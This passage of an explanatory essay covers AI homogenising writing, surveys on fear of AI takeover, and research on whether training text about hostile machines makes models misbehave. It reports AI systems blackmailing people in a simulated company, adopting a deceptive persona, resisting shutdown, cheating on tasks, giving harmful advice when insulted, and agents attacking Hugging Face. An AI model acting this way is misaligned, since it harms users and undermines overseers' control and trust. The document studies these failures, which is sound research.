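Copies of a model can share knowledge without sharing goals. If the buyer and the seller of a house each used a copy of the same model to negotiate, the copies could bargain against each other despite having identical weights, because their instructions would differ. Copies with the same goal can also compete if each applies it to itself. For example, if every copy's goal is to get the best score in a contest, only one can win. A hive mind in the full sense would need copies that all pursued the same outcome in the world, regardless of which copy achieved it.

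The agents that attacked Hugging Face were less united than a hive mind, but most of the active ones still joined in, so a group can be dangerous without being that united. This is a concern for anyone hoping to use some machines to guard others, because many agents could have the same flaw and act on it at the same time, with or without a plan.

### People who come to write and think alike

Models from different companies can resemble one another without exchanging anything. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as writing a story or a slogan. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used software to turn every answer into a list of numbers, then scored how similar two answers were, with 1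 as the maximum.

The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models usually compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore give less variety than people expect. They also worry that people who keep reading such answers will come to think alike.

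*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the answers are. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but many less common images also appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

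Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so we can't tell how much more uniform the models' answers are than people's. The studies also don't show how the models affect the people who use them. Researchers have to look at what people write with AI's help to learn that.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use a chatbot as they liked. Heavy chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essays were less creative and not in their own voice.

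People were assigned to groups at random, but those with a chatbot chose how much to use it. Of these 55 people, 28 had it write little or none of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, in which case the neutrality of their essays was partly their own. The study is also small, and people can submit a neutral essay without having changed their minds.

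A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem by using essays that people had already written. The researchers asked three models to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning a little, in various directions. The models changed it much more, and all in a similar direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America was not ready because the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. In the corrected version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but the conclusion is still that America is not ready.

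*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises other studies in which AI help reduced the variety of writers' words and meanings and moved writers towards opinions that the model's output favoured. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) that people's reasoning could also become less varied.

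The best evidence against that last step comes from programming. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 entries submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same data problem. After the release of ChatGPT, the wording of the programs grew more alike, especially in dull details such as variable names, but Burtch found no significant change in the variety of approaches over time.

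The choice of an arbitrary number in computer programs shows how strong the convergence in wording was. Many programs need a starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of such programs that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026, though hardly anyone cares which number a program uses.

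Burtch's explanation is that people decide what matters to them and leave the rest to the machine, so only the parts left to the machine become more alike. This fits the results, though the study could not show that AI caused them, and contests reward people for being different. Contests with more signs of AI use also had slightly more similar approaches on one measure, though the effect was about half as strong as for wording. If Burtch is right, approaches would converge too if people let the machine choose them.

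This kind of assimilation is much weaker than the Borg's. It needs no implant, nobody is forced into it, and a person who dislikes the result can write the next essay alone. Writing alone may be harder for people who depend on an implant to communicate. Huxiu reports that Synchron has added OpenAI's models to its system to suggest replies, so a user can choose one instead of spelling out their own. This saves a paralysed person a great deal of effort, but it also gives them a strong reason to accept a sentence that is only roughly what they meant.

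## What do people expect of advanced machines, and how much of it comes from fiction?

When asked whether people will lose control of AI, most Americans say it is at least somewhat likely. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025 and asked how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". In the survey, 63% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 53% said the same of the prediction "AI will destroy humanity".

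Their answers are not very consistent. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63% thought it likely that AI would become too clever for people to control, at least 24% must have called both predictions likely, although a machine that never surpasses people could hardly do so. In another question, only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

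One reason may be that the pollsters didn't offer "not sure" as an answer to the predictions. When they offered it in the question about AI's effect on humanity, 13% chose it. Many people probably have no settled forecast, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to a question about the indefinite future. Some who choose it may mean much less than an even chance. The 20% who called the destruction of humanity very likely are probably a better guide to how many people firmly expect it.

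### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys about human extinction have produced both higher and lower figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents. Three YouGov surveys also differ: one from April 2023, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and one from early 2026 about technology in general. In an older survey by Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, people answered on a scale from good to bad outcomes (ECN, 2019).

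| Survey | Americans surveyed | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
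| YouGov, February and March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Robots or AI are among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| Oxford survey, reported by ECN in 2019 | Adults | Advanced machine intelligence could be extremely bad, possibly causing extinction | 12% |

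Opinion may well have shifted between 2019 and 2026, but that can't explain the whole range, because the surveys that found 16% and 53% were only two months apart.

Much of the difference between the two polls comes from the form of the question. People who rate each danger separately can be concerned about all of them, but they have to compare the dangers if they may pick only three. In April 2023, when YouGov asked about nine dangers one by one, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. In August 2025, when respondents could pick at most three, 2% picked an alien invasion and 3% a zombie apocalypse. The figure for AI fell proportionally less, from 46% to 16%, so worry about AI seems more solid than worry about aliens. But AI still ranked behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

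Naming a danger also makes people more concerned. Early in the April 2023 survey, before YouGov had mentioned any particular cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Consistent answers would not produce this gap, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity is also concerned about humanity ending. The same effect may help explain why fewer people worried about "a technology" in 2026 than about AI in 2023, even though AI is a technology.

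Some changes to a survey that look important make little difference to its results. YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about AI and extinction earlier that April, and critics objected that the preceding questions had introduced frightening ideas, including one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". For its second survey, YouGov moved or dropped these questions and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both surveys, 46% were concerned.

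Whether a poll offers a middle option matters more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose this, while 39% chose more harm. The questions also differ in that Gallup did not ask about daily life. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed a random sample of 1,330 adults rather than volunteers, also offered a middle option and found that a similar share, 42%, expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years.

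Futurism reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67% of over 4,400 American adults believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. Those consequences could be anything from unemployment to a takeover, and such vague wording can make it easy to agree.

Headlines can add further distortion. In mid-September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject. All three articles may well describe one survey. If they do, "terrified" overstates the views of respondents who called the risk moderate.

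Support for keeping AI under human control also doesn't show that people expect to lose control of it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want this even if they think a takeover very unlikely, just as they can want strict rules for nuclear power stations without expecting a meltdown.

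### Do people expect machines to rule?

Pollsters usually ask about extinction, not subjugation. One exception is *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German survey of 1,004 people aged 16 and over that the digital industry association Bitkom published in October 2020. One in five respondents believed that machines would take over the world. Bitkom introduced this result by asking whether AI would one day enslave humanity, but people can expect machines to rule without expecting them to enslave anyone. One in four expected AI to fail and disappoint the high hopes for it.

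In a later survey of 1,003 Germans, Bitkom (2026) found that 49% worried about AI getting too much power, and 27% feared it would manipulate them. The 49% isn't directly comparable to the 2020 figure for belief in machine rule, which was less than half as large, because people worry about many things they don't expect to happen, and "too much power" might refer to software that decides who gets a loan.

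The most useful survey for separating rule by machines from absorption into them is *Scary Robots* (2019), in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. They described four hopes and four fears about AI to everyone who had heard of it, and asked whether people knew each idea, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. People rated their feelings and the likelihood on scales from 1 to 10. In the table, "concerned" and "unlikely" mean a score of 1 to 3, and "likely" means 8 to 10.

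| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Enhance people's bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Many people knew the idea of a takeover, and about twice as many thought it likely as thought it unlikely. The change that Kit Pedler feared when he invented the Cybermen was the least familiar of the eight ideas and the one that the fewest people expected. But its wording describes enhancement and doesn't mention force, so the responses don't show how many people expected machines to convert them against their will. The idea of computers "more powerful than us" also doesn't specify what the computers would do with their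 power.

Americans in 2026 seem to fear other people with AI more than AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That is closer to Jill Lepore's warning about the owners of machines than to Kevin Warwick's warning about the machines themselves. But *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll from September, found that most Americans also worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative.

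### Why fearful film-goers prove little

Several surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction hold different views about robots and AI. In 2017, for example, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Lee analysed a representative survey of 1,541 American adults and found that about a quarter reported a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. Exposure to science fiction was one of the factors associated with this fear, but the association does not show that science fiction caused it.

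People who already fear machines may choose films about them, or may remember those films better when a researcher asks what they have seen. Another factor, such as age, may instead affect both their viewing and their fears. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 young adults often watch films about hostile machines, but only 20 out of 100 older people do. Suppose also that the films have no effect, and that 60% of the young and 30% of the old are concerned whatever they watch. Of the 100 regular viewers, 48 young people and 6 older people would be concerned, or 54%. Of the 100 others, 12 young people and 24 older people would be concerned, or 36%. A survey would find a gap of 18 percentage points between regular viewers and the others, even though the films had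 no effect.

Researchers can correct for age by asking people how old they are, but it is harder to correct for a generally gloomy outlook. YouGov found that young people were also more worried than older people about climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, by about the same margin as for AI. If anxious people avoid frightening films, a survey could instead miss a real effect of watching them.

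Using AI regularly does not seem to stop people worrying about it, which doesn't fit very well with the popular explanation that people fear AI because they know little about the technology and fill the gap with films. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them, though some of this gap probably reflects age. By August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

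People rarely mention fiction when they talk about AI. Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and only 14 of the 622 who answered referred to fiction. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*. This is weak evidence that fiction has little influence, because people often forget where their ideas came from. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots, although most AI has no body. Cave and colleagues think this is partly because films and books so often give AI a body.

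### What the experiments found

An experiment can avoid these problems by deciding at random who watches or reads what. In one such experiment, psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward. People with a clearer understanding also linked such robots more closely to themselves, and people who made that link more strongly were more open to the technology. The researchers assigned only the films at random, so the film's effect on understanding is more certain than the later links. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that science fiction always makes people afraid.

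Stories can also have unexpected effects. In three experiments, political scientists found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. They found no sign that it reduced trust in politics, although many had supposed it would.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a fear closer to machine takeover, that of weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and journalists often illustrate the subject with pictures from films. Young and Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that scholars had often assumed science fiction shapes such debates but had hardly tested the idea, so they ran a survey experiment. In the title of their published article, they answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether science fiction affects political fact. People who had seen more films about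 frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But the researchers had not assigned people to watch those films, so this result, like those of other surveys of viewers, doesn't show that the films caused the opposition.

The name "Stop Killer Robots" seems to matter less than critics of the campaign suppose. Carpenter compared support for a campaign with that name to support for a campaign to ban "the use of fully autonomous weapons", and found that the label made no difference. Carpenter concludes that people fear these weapons because the weapons are frightening, and that campaigners are drawing on a concern that already exists. This is good evidence about the effect of the phrase "killer robots" in a survey question, but a lifetime of films could still have helped to make the weapons frightening in the first place.

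*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of the language that journalists and companies use about AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers asked Americans for their views before and after they read several pages of articles. The study had 815 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, for instance by saying that nobody understands how language models "think". Others read versions in which the researchers had replaced such phrases with neutral ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

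The human terms made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for language models and for the recommendation systems that suggest films or products, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions on 12 of 13 measures of opinion. Two earlier experiments, from 2024 and 2025, also found that words suggesting humanity or trustworthiness did not change people's overall judgements of AI products.

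Another 97 participants read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not, which is strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was. The results were inconclusive for the fear most relevant to subjugation, that people will lose control of AI.

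Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the change may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. To avoid repetition, they also asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, which makes a small change harder to detect. They didn't check whether the new opinions lasted. Still, the experiment gives better evidence that factual warnings can change minds than any of the surveys of film-goers gives that films can.

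### Fiction, news and expert warnings

Stories about hostile machines have been popular for decades, but opinions about AI have shifted within a few years. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. *The Terminator* and the Borg were equally available in all three years, so their existence alone can't explain the fall or the rise. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. News, work and people's own use of AI changed a good deal in that time and seem more likely causes.

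News doesn't change every opinion, though. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026, despite the reports about rogue agents. Perhaps people saw those incidents as a danger to the world rather than to their daily lives.

Fiction might still affect how people understand the news. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may find it easier to imagine where a report about escaped AI agents could lead. To test this, researchers would have to give the same news report to people who had just seen different films. Most surveys can't separate the influence of fiction from that of news. Cave and colleagues, for example, asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", which covers films, newspapers and friends.

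Fiction and expert warnings are also hard to separate in practice. Turing cited Butler's novel, and Vinge wrote science fiction himself, so people who have never read any fiction can still pick up its ideas from experts. Tracing a belief to fiction does not show that it is false, because experts may have good reasons for a fear they first met in a novel.

Research on these questions is thin. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% used experiments within surveys. They were surprised that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the studies, so researchers have hardly studied beliefs about the kind of machine that might take over.

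### Is Japan different?

Writers often contrast a West that fears robots with a Japan that loves them, and they usually trace the difference to fiction. Their Western examples are *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, and their Japanese example is Astro Boy, the heroic robot child whom the artist Osamu Tezuka introduced in the early 1950s. If the contrast were real, it would be some evidence that stories shape what people expect of machines.

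The data only partly support the contrast. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their countries. But if Japanese culture made people love robots, even this sample should probably have shown some sign of it.

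Two years later, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared the staff of an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but in a test of how quickly people pair ideas, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and associated weapons more strongly with robots. The researchers concluded that economics, government policy and other differences probably explain Japan's use of robots better than attitudes do.

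Newer polls about AI do find a difference. When Ipsos surveyed 31 countries in 2023, only about a quarter of people in Japan said that products using AI made them nervous, one of the lowest shares among the countries surveyed, compared with more than 60% in Britain and the United States. But the Japanese were not especially excited about AI either. People in Japan tend to choose moderate answers in surveys on many subjects, which could make them look both less nervous and less excited than they are.

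Even a real difference would not show that fiction caused it. Japan has an ageing population and a shortage of workers, so its people may have more to gain from machines and less reason to fear for their jobs. Not all Japanese fiction portrays machines favourably, either. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a policewoman with an almost entirely artificial body merges with a rogue program. She agrees to this, unlike the Borg's victims, but the film still shows that Japanese audiences know the idea of absorption.

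Only about a tenth of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed covered several countries, so better comparisons are needed. The United States accounted for 28.3% of the studies and Japan for 6.0%. Attitudes to a robot dog or a shopping app are also a poor guide to whether people expect machines to rule them.

### The Borg and the Cybermen

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Borg or the Cybermen. The two people who mentioned *Star Trek* to Cave and colleagues may have been thinking of the ship's talking computer, or of Data, an android who serves loyally on the *Enterprise*, rather than the Borg.

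The British survey offers a hint that people can know a story about conversion very well without treating it as a forecast about AI. *Doctor Who* had been showing the Cybermen to British audiences for about half a century, yet only 13% of respondents said they had heard that AI might make people more machine than human, though some viewers probably did not connect the survey's wording, which mentioned enhancing bodies, with the Cybermen. The idea that computers might become more powerful than people was much better known, but many other stories, as well as newspapers and scientists, have spread it, so removing any one series would probably have made little difference.

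A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show some people an episode about the Borg, others a film about machines that exterminate humanity, and others a space adventure with no hostile machines. Some weeks later, they could ask everyone how likely they thought extinction, rule by machines and forced conversion were. If the Borg episode raised only the expectation of conversion, viewers would have taken a specific idea from it. If it raised all three, it would have made them more fearful of machines in general. But most adults have already met such stories, so the experiment would mainly measure the effect of a reminder. Measuring the effect of a first encounter would require people who had never seen anything like the Borg, and they may be hard to find.

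## Do stories about hostile machines change how AI systems behave?

Text about AI in a language model's training data can change how the model behaves when it plays the role of an AI. Experiments show this fairly clearly in small models, though later training can weaken or reverse the effect. Fiction's contribution is much less clear, because nobody has yet separated the effect of stories about hostile machines from that of news, research and argument about them.

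### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in novels, film summaries, news reports, forum posts and other text. Developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant and have it continue the text from there. If the AI characters in its training text mostly lie to their makers and resist shutdown, the most likely continuation may be one in which this assistant does the same.

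Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, raised this possibility under his online name, TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The hypothesis is that people's fear of treacherous machines leads them to write about such machines, and that this writing then helps to produce them. A model could act treacherously by playing a familiar role, without any desire for power.

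Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration that the mechanism can work. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included transcripts of that research, which were not science fiction.

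Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", but noted that AI misbehaviour often closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, they may have been correct, or researchers may find only what they look for. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article argued that fictional machines resist shutdown for the same reason real ones would, which is that staying on helps them achieve their goals. If so, an AI could behave like HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without having learned anything from the film.

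### Training models on different text about AI

To find out whether such text matters, researchers have to vary it and keep the rest of the training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights each, small by current standards. One model trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers replaced most documents about AI with more of the remaining text. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which an AI faced a serious choice. The AI behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

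The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for these so that they could check whether any effect carried over to them.

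The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer. The last column gives the results after further training on conversations and preferred answers, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
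| Ordinary amount plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary amount plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised the rate only slightly, and only on the questions they covered.

Part of the fall from 45% to 31% may come from a weaker tendency to choose answers by their position. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. The model trained on the ordinary text had the strongest tendency of this kind, which would pull its score towards 50% whatever it had learned about AI. A weaker tendency can't explain the 9% score, because a model has to prefer the good answers to score that low.

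The results after further training don't fit the hypothesis well. The model trained on extra bad examples chose the bad answer 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees plenty of bad behaviour in early training represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. If that is right, removing every fictional villain from the training data could make the final model behave worse.

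The timing of the bad examples also mattered. When the researchers added them only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, the rate rose to 67%, and it was still 42% after further training. When they added them in the last 1%, the figures were 74% and 43%. So bad examples could make the final model better or worse than the baseline, depending on when the researchers added them. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may have played a part.

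These models were too weak to work as agents, so the test measured only which answer they picked. It was also an easy test for a well-trained model. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 picked the bad answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. Good examples in pretraining also did not fully protect the small models. All four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects when the researchers trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport.

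### Was it the fiction?

The filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove text about AI covered both fiction and nonfiction. It removed any document that named one of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, one of 29 AI safety organisations, or one of nine AI companies. It also removed any document that used one of 151 general terms, such as "transformer", the name of a common type of neural network, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including a news report about a public meeting on the Pentagon's use of AI.

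The improvement from filtering therefore shows the effect of removing most discussion of AI, and stories may account for all, some or none of that improvement. The invented documents were also mixed, including imitation research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science-fiction passages and film summaries.

The researchers tested some stories separately, but only stories about good characters. They took public-domain fiction such as *Huckleberry Finn* and had it rewritten to include a cheerful, loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about serious choices, perhaps because the documents closely resembled the test, while the stories were mostly plot and scenery.

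Researchers trained a model on another set of about 29,000 stories, which featured a virtuous being not described as an AI, and then told the model that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on this approach, calls the results "mildly positive". The model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But the researchers had also filtered out most text about AI from its training data, which improves the score even without the stories, so it is hard to say how much the stories helped.

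### Why Claude blackmailed people in a test

The best-known real example of the hypothesis is Claude's blackmail in a company simulated by Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it mostly to a gap in Claude's safety training. They also considered whether Anthropic's training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or whether Claude had drawn a bad lesson from training meant for other purposes.

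But when they ran a reduced version of the later training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. This suggests that the training failed to remove the behaviour rather than created it.

They argue that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They support this with a test in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a random name instead of "Claude". This fits the idea that the model behaves worse when it drifts from the character Anthropic trained it to play. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, and the experiment can't show where the other character came from.

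Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science-fiction stories. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by removing such stories from the training data.

They did test adding better stories. They generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Some narrated an AI's thoughts as it set healthy boundaries or coped with self-criticism. Training on stories alone reduced misconduct. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

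This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, at least when developers write it for the purpose and train on it separately. It is only indirect evidence that fiction caused the bad behaviour, because stories could correct behaviour that the model learned from something else. The researchers are unsure which feature of the stories helped, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

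### What the headlines said

Leistner reported in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* that Anthropic thought fictional stories online had caused the attempts. Ars Technica ran a similar headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

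Anthropic's statements differ on whether science fiction is to blame. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's post on X, which attributes the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That text could include novels, news reports or papers on AI safety. The company's shorter public account, by Kutasov and colleagues, traces the behaviour to the pretrained model and does not name science fiction as the source. Only the technical version names science fiction, and it qualifies the claim with "most likely".

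The journalists did not invent the connection between science fiction and the blackmail, and Ars Technica quotes the cautious sentence in its second paragraph. But a reader who saw only the headlines would think Anthropic had traced the blackmail to science fiction, when it had traced it to pretraining and was guessing about the role of science fiction.

### Does the effect survive later training?

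The AI Futures Project has a stake in whether writing about hostile AI does harm, because it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes badly wrong. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than pretraining. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator, even though the web is full of writing about the Terminator.

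The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained one model on fake documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks and another on documents saying the opposite. The first model cheated more, but the difference mostly disappeared after even simple training aimed at behaviour.

A more recent study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that such effects are fragile. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about an imaginary shipping world, in which AI clerks assign work by the rules of a charter rather than by price. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lower price,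 the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The results are compatible if later training preserves earlier effects when it rewards the same behaviour and overrides them when it rewards something else. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the documents' effects. Baines and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI in which similar effects tended to disappear during further training in reasoning, so such effects may last only if later training reinforces them.

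On this view, stories about hostile machines should matter most in situations that later training does not cover, as Anthropic believes happened with Claude 4. They should matter less where developers reward an agent heavily for results. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack partly to training that rewarded cheating, and a model could learn to cheat from such training alone.

Even if these stories do affect AI systems, an individual writer has little reason to stop writing them. The AI Futures Project says that anything it writes would add very little, and that companies can choose what their models train on. Companies could remove stories about treacherous AI or label them as bad examples. They could also add stories about good AI, which worked much better than removal in the small models that Tice and colleagues trained.

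### Models also learn from human characters

A model might learn to blackmail people from a story with no machines in it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until insulted, then gives subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, compared with less than 1% without those 100 stories. It never did so when the user stayed polite.

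Models can also pick up attitudes that characters never state. In some of the stories, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets but seems, from their body language, to dislike them. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 66% when the character seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

The models learned more from characters who resembled an AI assistant. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the models showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. If pretraining works the same way, a Borg drone would probably have little influence on a chatbot, since the drone is neither polite nor helpful. HAL 9000 would be a worse example to learn from, because he is courteous and competent until he turns on the crew.

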